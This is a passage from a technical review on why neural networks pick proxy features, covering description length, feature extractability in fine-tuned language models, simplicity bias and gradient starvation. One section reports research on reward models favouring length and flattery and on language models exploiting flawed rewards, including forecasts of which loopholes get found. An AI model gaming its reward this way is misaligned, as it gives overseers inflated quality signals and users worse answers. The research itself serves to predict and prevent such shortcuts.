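Each of their contests tested only one edge of this window, but both edges might appear in one data set. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, shape 85%, and a rule combining the watermark with colour 100%. Encoding each label then takes 0.811 bits with colour, 0.610 with shape, and none with the watermark rule. If describing the three rules takes 50, 500 and 5,000 bits, shape overtakes colour at about 2,200 examples, and the watermark rule overtakes shape at about 7,400. If the watermark rule took only 1,000 bits, there would be no window, and the network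 would go straight from colour to the watermark rule at about 1,170 examples.

This calculation ignores rules that mix features. Because shape is wrong 15% of the time, colour still helps a network that already uses shape. If their errors are independent, using both leaves 0.511 bits per label. If the lengths add up, the combined rule takes 550 bits, and shape alone is never the best choice, because the combination beats both single-feature rules by the time shape beats colour. More data would reduce reliance on colour without eliminating it. A complex proxy can only improve predictions if the true feature leaves some uncertainty, and a simple proxy may reduce that uncertainty too.

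Marty and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only rules with separate features, and that real tasks often contain several partly predictive features that interact. Their images were very simple, and they tested only one small architecture, because each estimate required training many networks from scratch. To use the method, an engineer would have to know the candidate features in advance and be able to scramble each one without changing the others.

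They also measured the lengths by training the same kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. Their result shows that how a network learns each feature separately can predict which one it will use when the features compete. It doesn't show that training searches for the shortest description, and code length may just be a measure of learning speed. The lengths would also change if the network had been pretrained, since it might already compute some of the features.

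### Why a compressed layer can still memorise

Description length also fixes a flaw in how the bottleneck explains generalisation. The bottleneck doesn't measure how much the encoder, the part of a network that turns the input into a representation, had to learn from the training set. An encoder can therefore memorise every training label and still look highly compressed, even if it does no better than guessing on new images.

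Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, showed that compression guarantees generalisation only if the encoder is fixed independently of the training data. Even then the guarantee can be very weak, since learning some distributions with only 2 bits of entropy to within 1% error could take 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Deep networks learn their encoder from the same data, so a compressed output does not guarantee that they will generalise.

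Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a term for the complexity of the encoder. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, they proved that the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new examples and on its training set, is at most of the order of

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n)

where S is the training set and n is its size. I(X;T|Y) is the information that the layer holds about the input beyond the label. I(encoder;S) measures how much the encoder reveals about the data that trained it. For the memorising encoder, this term is about n bits if the labels are random, so the bound no longer promises a small gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues present compression as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

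A short description of the weights keeps the added term small, because an encoder can't contain more information about its training set than the number of bits needed to describe the encoder. Yang and colleagues estimate this description length with the prequential excess, which they call the regret. They computed it for 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the same range of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues, and compared how well it correlated with the generalisation gap against the earlier results.

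| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information in a layer beyond the label | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Layer and encoder information combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Kawaguchi and colleagues got a slightly better result for the combined measure, 0.85 and 0.76, with a different estimate of the encoder term. Yang and colleagues found similarly strong correlations for the regret in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three networks that had barely learned the task had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length.

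Some of this correlation probably comes from how the two quantities are defined. Each block of labels is new to the network that encodes it, so the regret per example is an average loss on unseen data minus the final network's training loss. The generalisation gap is the final network's loss on unseen data minus the same training loss. Because the two overlap so much, the regret should predict the gap well even if the theory about description length is wrong.

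The generalisation gap also does not show which feature a network relies on, because the new images come from the same distribution as the training set. In the coloured digits, there is no gap in accuracy for a network that follows shape or for one that follows colour and memorises nothing, yet only the colour network fails when the colours are reversed. With the rule lengths used above, the colour network would also have the lower regret, at 50 bits compared with 500 for the shape network.

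## Can we tell in advance which features a fine-tuned language model will use?

Most language models first learn to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining) and are then adapted to a task with far less data (fine-tuning). A pretrained network already computes many features of its input, so before fine-tuning, a developer can measure how easily the network could use each one.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

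Probe accuracy is a poor measure of this ease. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) froze the language model ELMo and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. They also trained probes on random tags, one assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which a probe could only memorise. On ELMo's lowest layer, probes scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encoded the random tags better.

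They then measured the prequential code length of the tags, using the probe to predict each new block. The real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random ones and predicted badly until then. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, while ranking them by code length was always correct.

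A feature's extractability is its code length for a particular pretrained model, and a shorter code means the feature is easier to extract. The same feature can have very different code lengths in different models. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared versions of the model RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. More pretraining shortened the codes for most linguistic features, mostly within the first 100 million words.

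Zhang and colleagues also estimated the length of the rule alone. This estimate was generally lowest for untrained networks, because the probes learned so little from them that there was hardly any rule to describe. The total code length is safer for comparing features because it stays high when a probe fails.

### Extractability and evidence

BERT is an example of why extractability might matter. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap were labeled as implications. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

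Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a fine-tuned model's use of a proxy depends on how extractable the proxy is compared with the feature that determines the label, which they call the target. It also depends, they proposed, on how much evidence the training data contain against the proxy. Their training sets contain examples with both features, examples with neither, and proxy-only examples, which have label 0 because they lack the target. The share of proxy-only examples measures the evidence against the proxy. No training example has the target alone.

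They define relative extractability as

code length of the proxy / code length of the target

A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract. To measure the proxy's code length, the researchers trained the model to distinguish examples with only the proxy from examples with neither feature. They let all the weights change, so each measurement was a small fine-tuning run on a single feature.

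### One pair, step by step

Their first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, drawn from 50,000 possible numbers, and a small LSTM with no pretraining. The proxy was the presence of a 2. In one task, the target was that the first and last numbers were equal. A sequence with both features might be

7, 31, 2, 904, 18, 55, 6, 410, 93, 7

Half of the 200,000 training sequences were of this kind, with label 1. The other half had no 2 and different numbers at the ends, with label 0. A network could classify them all correctly by detecting a 2 or by comparing the ends. Changing the last 7 to a 12 shows which rule the network has learned, because the correct label is now 0 but a network that detects a 2 still outputs 1.

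Lovering and colleagues then replaced some of the training data with proxy-only sequences. At a rate of 1%, 2,000 of the 101,000 sequences that contain a 2 are proxy-only. The code length for detecting a 2 was about 370 bits, and specifying the exceptions would take roughly 14,000 more. Comparing the ends had a code length of 398,000 bits, so looking for a 2 still gives a much shorter description. Even when half the data are proxy-only, the exceptions take only about 138,000 bits. Description length therefore predicts that the network will not switch to comparing the ends, and the network did fail to learn that rule even when a large share of the examples contradicted the proxy.

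In another task, the target was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits and was slightly easier to extract than the proxy. The network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples (200 sequences) were proxy-only.

The codes for two of the four targets were longer than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels with no model, because of the same early overfitting that Blier and Ollivier found. These code lengths are therefore better for ranking the features than for measuring the rules.

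### Twenty grammar tasks

Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it ungrammatical. The target is whether the verb agrees with its subject, "teachers". The proxy is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. That noun is "lawyer" in both versions, so a model that used the proxy would accept both.

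They combined three grammatical rules with proxies such as sentence length, tense and particular words to make 20 data sets of 2,000 sentences each. For each data set, they found the lowest proxy-only rate at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The table gives the rank correlation between that rate and three measures of extractability.

| Model | Relative extractability | Code length of the proxy alone | Code length of the target alone |
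|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative values in the first column mean that models needed less evidence against the proxy when the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was the easier of the two, models often learned it without seeing any proxy-only examples. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the proxy's code length alone predicted how much evidence models needed almost as well as comparing it with the target's code length did.

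With 20 data sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, so the GPT-2 result is only just significant. The data sets also share three grammatical rules and a handful of proxies, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

Lovering and colleagues measured the target's code length indirectly, because it is hard to write sentences that have the target without the proxy. They trained the model to tell examples with both features from examples with only the proxy. On the number sequences, where they could also measure the target directly, the two methods ranked the targets in the same order, though for the target that required comparing the ends of a sequence, one method gave 398,000 bits and the other 607,000.

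They also acknowledge not having shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Something else, such as how often the feature mattered during pretraining, could affect both its extractability and its use. One test they suggest is to train the model on an intermediate task that makes the target more extractable. If extractability is the cause, the model should then need less evidence against the proxy.

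Later work supports part of the idea in larger models. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations that the models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the models on some places and tested whether they answered "crab" for European cities left out of the fine-tuning data. Across 70 relations, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original model predicted this generalisation well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for how well the model recalled the relation, how many examples and answers it had, and how common the places or other subjects were in text. These experiments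 show that models generalise better from features that are easy to read, but they did not test which of two competing features a model will choose.

### Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability matters in the same way in this kind of training. The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing positively if a target feature was present and negatively if it was absent. Openings with the target usually also contained a proxy.

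| Target | Proxy | Relative extractability | Proxy-only examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |

The last column is the rate at which the model earned a high reward on proxy-only prompts. Three further tasks had relative extractabilities from 1.33 to 5.64, and the models with the most extractable targets did well on those prompts whatever the share of proxy-only examples in training. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations between relative extractability and reward when training contained no proxy-only examples, but they show these only in plots, without coefficients. The pattern also held in a second set of tasks about toxic text and in a larger GPT-2, although they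 reused the smaller model's code lengths for the larger one.

Models that succeeded on proxy-only prompts had not always learned the target. Most of the models with hard targets still did poorly on target-only prompts, which never appeared in training. In the task about spaces, a high proxy-only rate also sharply reduced the reward on prompts with both features, perhaps because the model had learned to write negatively regardless of the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only training runs that worked to some degree.

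In these experiments, the reward depended on the target, and the proxy was a feature of the prompt. In practice, the reward often comes from a model that has learned its own proxies.

### What reward models pick up

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

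matches people's choices. Anything that preferred answers tend to have in common can raise the score. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, examined a standard reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores correlated strongly with the length of an answer, and less strongly with its tone and with how much it agreed with or flattered the user. These correlations alone don't establish reliance, because longer answers may also be better.

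Ye and colleagues then trained a reward model with penalties for such shortcuts, which brought all three correlations close to zero. The model scored 87.8% on a benchmark of preference judgements, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of about the same size. But they chose the shortcuts from earlier reports of biased reward models, without measuring how extractable length, tone and agreement were or forecasting which would have the most influence.

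*UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled data for candidate shortcuts, without needing a trained model at this stage. In one part of a preference benchmark, most of the strongest candidates were length and formatting features of the *rejected* answers. In the safety part, the odds of finding an apologetic refusal were 161 times as high for one label as for the other. The method can find proxies nobody had thought to look for, but it measures how well they predict the label, not how easily a given model could learn them (their extractability). A forecast needs both, and no published study seems to have used extractability to predict a reward model's proxies before training it.

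Researchers have been better at predicting how models exploit a flawed reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems while another language model judged its answers. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit any of them, the product of the two rates predicted which kind it would exploit first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this in only six.

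This predictor differs from extractability. A classifier's training examples contain the proxy regardless of what the classifier outputs, but reinforcement learning can only reward an answer that the model produces. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the model almost never produced these answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data.

The outcome also depends on more than the starting model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tried to predict when a coding model would exploit a loophole in the reward in at least half of its answers. A model that exploited it more often at the start did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The order of the training problems, the number of answers sampled for each problem and the learning rate all changed the timing, even for the same starting model. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller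 model predicted the timing much better, with a median error of 11.3%.

### A theory of reasoning shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts when a model earns its reward only for final answers. They divide a problem into a reasoning feature C, which gives the right answer everywhere, and a shortcut S, which works on the training problems. Their first theorem has two assumptions. One is that once S is known, C adds nothing to predicting the reward in training. The other is that S takes far fewer examples to learn than C, starting from random weights. The theorem concludes that the model can earn the full training reward with a representation T that depends only on S and so carries no further information about C:

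I(T;C|S) = 0

This equation holds for any function of S. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut solution exists, but the argument that training finds it also relies on the claim that training favours features that are easier to learn. Although the paper describes the result in terms of the information bottleneck, the proof does not use the compression term I(X;T).

The second theorem gives a lower bound on the average loss of a model that uses the shortcut on new kinds of problem:

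loss ≥ (1 − η)δ

Here η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and δ is the lowest average loss on the others. If η is 0.9 and δ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.05, no matter how many more examples of the same kind are added to the training set. But the bound assumes that the model has learned the shortcut.

Shortcuts are often, but not always, easier to learn. Some of the targets that Lovering's and Cruz's groups tested were more extractable than the proxies. With enough data, Marty and colleagues' image networks also used a watermark that was much harder to learn than the digit's shape. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the shortcut is hard or the reasoning is easy.

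Measuring difficulty from random weights is also a poor fit for their experiment. They rewrote 472 mathematics problems to change a rule, for example so that addition comes before multiplication. The shortcut was to apply the usual rule, which they treat as almost trivial to learn. That is plausible only because the models had already learned it in pretraining. A network with random weights would have to learn the usual order of operations too. Extractability in the pretrained model would be a better measure, but they did not calculate it.

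In the experiment, a model with 7 billion weights scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones when it was rewarded only for final answers. With rewards for correct intermediate steps, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. This suggests that rewarding correct steps makes models less likely to use the usual rule, but the experiment didn't test whether ease of learning explains the difference.

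### Ranking proxies before training

A developer could combine these methods into a forecast:

1. List candidate proxies, using known biases and an automated search of the labelled data. Include the feature that the model is supposed to use.
2. Count how often each feature agrees with the label, and how many examples have the proxy without the intended feature.
3. For each feature, build a data set in which it alone determines the label. Measure its code length by fine-tuning the exact pretrained model that will be used, with the planned settings and several random seeds.
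4. Add the cost of the labels that the feature gets wrong in the real training data, and rank the features by total description length.
5. Write down the ranking, fine-tune a small pilot model, and change one feature at a time in test examples to see which ones it relies on.

Suppose we want to train a reward model on pairs of answers and have the following measurements, with all numbers invented.

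| Feature of the preferred answer | Code length (bits) | Agrees with the label | Total for 10,000 pairs (bits) | Total for 50,000 pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 200 | 65% | **9,500** | 46,900 |
| Agrees more with the user | 1,500 | 70% | 10,300 | 45,600 |
| More accurate | 6,000 | 85% | 12,100 | **36,500** |

With 10,000 pairs, the developer should worry most about length. With 50,000 pairs, accuracy gives the shortest description, and agreement with the user is the leading proxy. Relative extractability alone would rank the features the same way for both amounts of data, because it doesn't account for how often each feature is right. Marty and colleagues tested a calculation like this on small image networks, but it still needs testing on language models.

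For reinforcement learning, the developer should also measure how often the starting model produces each kind of unwanted answer and how often the reward accepts it. Checks during training can then detect problems that were not forecast. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used a probe to score checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from during training. Some checkpoints with high scores exploited the reward in under 5% of their answers, but this rate reached 37% after 20 more training steps. Checkpoints with low scores that were already exploiting the reward in 15–30% of their answers reached only 25%.

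### Where the ranking can fail

The ranking can't include a proxy that nobody has listed. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading language models could reliably read a training set and identify the signals that would later cause unintended behaviour. An automated search is also limited to the kinds of feature it can express. In one part of the preference benchmark, *UNMASK* tested 95 candidates and found none significant. There may have been no shortcuts, or the search may have been unable to express them.

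Step 3 may also be impractical for some features. An answer is easy to lengthen but hard to make more accurate without changing anything else. The intended feature may also lack a reliable label, since developers usually use people's preferences as a substitute for the quality they want. If the data used to measure the "accuracy" feature contain a simpler clue to the right label, the feature's measured code length will be too short and the forecast too optimistic.

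Real models can also rely on several features, whereas the extractability experiments tested one target against one proxy. The ranking might correctly put length first but be a poor guide to how much the model will rely on it, or whether the model will rely almost as much on agreement with the user. A small pilot can also be misleading, because a feature that is too complex to be worth learning from 10,000 pairs may be worth learning from the full data set.

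## Do networks prefer short descriptions or what is easy to learn?

Code length has been a fairly good guide to feature use so far. That may be because training favours rules with short descriptions, or because networks use whatever gradient descent reaches first and code length measures learning speed. A rule called parity can distinguish these explanations, whereas comparing colour with shape can't, because colour is usually both shorter to describe and faster to learn.

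### A short rule that networks find hard

Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits, and only 10 of them matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of those 10 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 bits out of 20, so naming the right ones takes log₂ 184,756 ≈ 17.5 bits. The instruction to check whether an odd number of them are 1 adds a small fixed amount. Listing the label of every possible input would take over a million bits.

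A learner with unlimited computing power could find the rule from very few examples. Any two candidate parities disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is below 1%.

Gradient descent can't search like this. It makes small changes that lower the average loss, and finding only some of a parity's relevant bits doesn't lower it. A network that has found nine of the ten relevant bits still gets half the labels wrong, because the tenth bit reverses the answer half the time. Early in training, the gradient therefore contains almost no information about which bits matter. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a long series of hardness results for parities, starting with Kearns's 1998 work on learners that see only averages over the data. Such learners need exponentially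 many averages to find the hardest parities.

Kolmogorov complexity, the standard universal measure of simplicity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. It doesn't include the work of finding that program, so the parity is very simple by this measure. A prequential code does include the bits needed to encode every label that the network can't yet predict. If the network guesses for its first 20,000 examples, their labels take 20,000 bits to encode, over a thousand times the 17.5 bits needed to name the relevant positions.

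The two measures can rank rules in opposite orders. For example, one rule gives each of the 20 bits its own weight and checks whether the weighted sum is positive. At 4 bits per weight, this rule takes 80 bits to state, far more than the parity rule, but a network can learn it well from a few hundred examples.

### Short in which language?

Even description length alone depends on the language used. In a language with a symbol for XOR, the parity of ten bits can be written as the ten bits' names joined by nine XOR symbols. In a language that can only list the combinations of bits that give label 1, it takes 512 entries, each specifying all ten bits.

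Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, describe the same effect across all 65,536 ways of sorting objects with four yes-or-no properties into two groups. A language with nine logical operators can express any of these in at most eight symbols. If the only operator is "not both", some need as many as 16 symbols, and if the only operators are "or" and "not", some need as many as 35.

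Kolmogorov complexity reduces this problem without removing it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes every length by at most a fixed constant, but the constant can be larger than the difference between the rules. In the invented example, the colour rule takes 50 bits and the shape rule takes 500, so with a constant of 1,000 bits, either rule could be the shorter one in another language. Encoding the objects as strings in a different way can also change which rule has the shorter program.

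Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose that ease of learning is more basic than description length. Their evidence comes from quantifiers, which are words such as "most" and "some". Nearly all quantifiers in human languages are monotone. For example, if most people like hiking, then most people like going outdoors, because hiking is a way of going outdoors. How easily neural networks learned a quantifier predicted how monotone it was much better than the length of its logical formula did, and adding the formula's length improved the prediction very little. The quantifiers that were easy for LSTMs were largely also easy for transformers, a quite different type of network.

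This is evidence about which meanings languages have words for, and it doesn't help much in predicting which of two features a network will use. The agreement between network types also doesn't hold in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiments, where opposite rules were easier for LSTMs and transformers to learn.

### Transformers, perceptrons and parities

Paren built data sets from parities because a parity's difficulty is easy to control. Longer strings make a parity less available, and reversing some of the labels makes it less predictive. Paren trained small transformers and multilayer perceptrons on parities that matched the label between 60% and 100% of the time.

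When some labels were wrong, the transformers tended to learn the parity anyway, whereas the perceptrons often memorised the wrong labels. The perceptrons did better on long parities with few or no wrong labels, which the transformers often failed to learn at all. The perceptrons also improved steadily with more data.

Paren did not match the two types of network. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron. Paren also trained the transformer, but not the perceptron, with weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation. The transformer's resistance to noise may come partly from these differences, so the comparison is weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

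Comparing only the transformers avoids this problem. Paren trained them on an 18-bit parity without noise, first for 10,000 steps regardless of dataset size, and then for 1.25 steps per example, so that each example came up equally often at every dataset size.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
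|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

(The two set-ups are identical at 8,000 examples, so the gap in that row shows how much results vary between runs.)

When every run had 10,000 steps, the transformers memorised the smallest data set and could not fit the largest one. The parity rule stays the same length however many examples there are, so the more labels it accounts for, the more it shortens their description. A preference for short descriptions should therefore have become more visible with more data, but these runs were limited by how far gradient descent could get in the steps allowed.

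Other results in the paper do suggest a preference for structure. Both types of network learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs. Memorising those examples would have fitted the training data equally well, but the networks found the rule that also worked on the other inputs.

### Availability without a change in length

Hermann and colleagues varied availability separately from predictivity. In their artificial data, a core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut matched it no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by increasing its size in the input, by a factor of up to 64 in some experiments. Their measure of bias, the network's excess reliance on the shortcut, runs from −1 to 1.

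When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. If it was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed little bias on the same kind of data, but adding one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced it.

Description length in the universal sense can't explain this. It takes about 6 bits to record that one feature is 64 times as large as the other, and the rest of the rule stays the same. Learning speed is a better explanation, because a larger input produces a larger gradient. But larger inputs also produce larger gradients in a linear model, so learning one feature faster at the start doesn't by itself determine which feature a network ends up using.

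Hermann and colleagues explain the role of nonlinearity with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that treats a very wide network as a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For each feature, let a be its size in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A more predictive feature has a larger μ. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their sizes, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

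a × μ

A feature that matches the label 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that matches it 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The bias therefore favors the less predictive feature once it is about 24% larger. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its strength. It also relies on several approximations, including a simplified kernel and classes with very little spread.

The pattern extends to images. A network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. On the Waterbirds dataset, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and they classified the birds better when Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour.

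### When the simplest feature takes over

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found a more extreme preference. The paper defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify examples with it. A feature needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side. A "slab" feature, whose positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, needs four.

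Three types of network learned from data with one linear feature and many slab features. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the linear one. Shuffling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Four image networks given pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck likewise ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy using photographs alone.

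Networks still preferred the linear feature when it was less predictive than the slab features. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so that it could classify at most 95% correctly. The slab features, now with seven bands, could still classify every example correctly. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but networks trained on both stayed at about 95%, even after a search over training settings.

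The networks may have found the best description even though they relied on the linear feature. That feature leaves a tenth of the labels undetermined, at 1 bit each, so a slab rule saves only 0.1 bits per label. If a network has to guess the labels of n examples before it learns the slab rule, encoding those labels takes about n bits. The slab rule therefore gives a shorter prequential description than the linear rule only if the networks could learn it from less than a tenth of their training data.

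Later work has made the finding more precise and somewhat less extreme. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined a feature for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have the bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that, when the starting weights are small, the units soon cluster around a few directions. On data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias grows stronger later in training, and Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining experiments showed that a feature can remain in the representation even when the output does not depend on it.

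### How one feature can starve another

*Gradient starvation* is an account of how an easy feature suppresses a harder one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory for the standard classification loss in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

With this loss, the pull of an example on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose colour always matches the label in the coloured digits. At first p is 0.5 and the pull is 0.5. Once the network has learned to use colour and p reaches 0.99, the pull is 0.01. The images still show the shapes, but the signal for learning them is a fiftieth of what it was at first.

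Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with two interacting features. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They counter this by penalising large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning. On the Colored MNIST data with corrupted labels, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% when the colours were reversed. On celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

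The penalty didn't remove colour from the network. On coloured images without digits, the ordinary and the penalised networks both followed the misleading colour and scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the shape could outweigh it when both were present. (For Colored MNIST, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which makes the result a demonstration of control and not a fair estimate of performance.)

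These experiments support a gradient-based explanation, because changing the loss changed which feature the network relied on while the data stayed the same. But in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments with large learning rates, high confidence worked against the proxy instead of protecting it, because it increased the influence of examples where the proxy failed. Gradient starvation should matter most when such examples are rare or absent.

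Hermann and colleagues object that the theory's measure of a feature's strength combines predictivity with availability, so it can't show how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

### Measuring complexity by training

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where these cues disagreed. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all strongly preferred colour. The convolutional network also used some of the other cues, favouring size, then shape, then orientation. On photographs of faces, networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age.

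Scimeca and colleagues explain these preferences by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so they instead found the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. It needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even their largest network, with 273,000 weights, did not reach that error on orientation. This order, from colour to orientation, matches the order in which networks preferred the cues.

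But a network of a given size only passes this test if gradient descent can train it to fit the cue. A much smaller network might be able to represent orientation, but with weights that training never finds. The estimate therefore mixes the length of a rule with the difficulty of learning it, and agreement across four cues can't separate the two. The prequential code that Marty and colleagues later used also depends on training.

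Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that classified by shape, size or orientation, perturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. When the perturbations were large enough, these networks moved towards using colour, while networks that already used colour kept using it. This suggests that colour-based solutions occupy a larger region of weight space. The size of such regions can be studied without training.

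### The case for a built-in preference

In the strongest evidence for a real preference for short descriptions, researchers picked weights at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used networks that take 7 bits and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so writing down all the outputs gives a string of 128 bits. They sampled random weights 100 million times and estimated the complexity K of each resulting function f by how well a standard compression method could shorten its string. The probability of getting a function fell roughly as

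P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. If a is 1 and two rules both reach this limit, a rule that is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. In ordinary networks, the probability of each function falls with complexity at a rate that almost exactly cancels this growth, so random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. To test whether this matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by starting tanh networks with much larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complicated functions that random weights now usually produced one of them. After training on half of the inputs, these networks did much worse on the other half than ordinary networks when the true rule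 was simple.

They also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits all m random examples. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, although random sampling involves no gradients. In a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the same group found that larger starting weights also hurt performance on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

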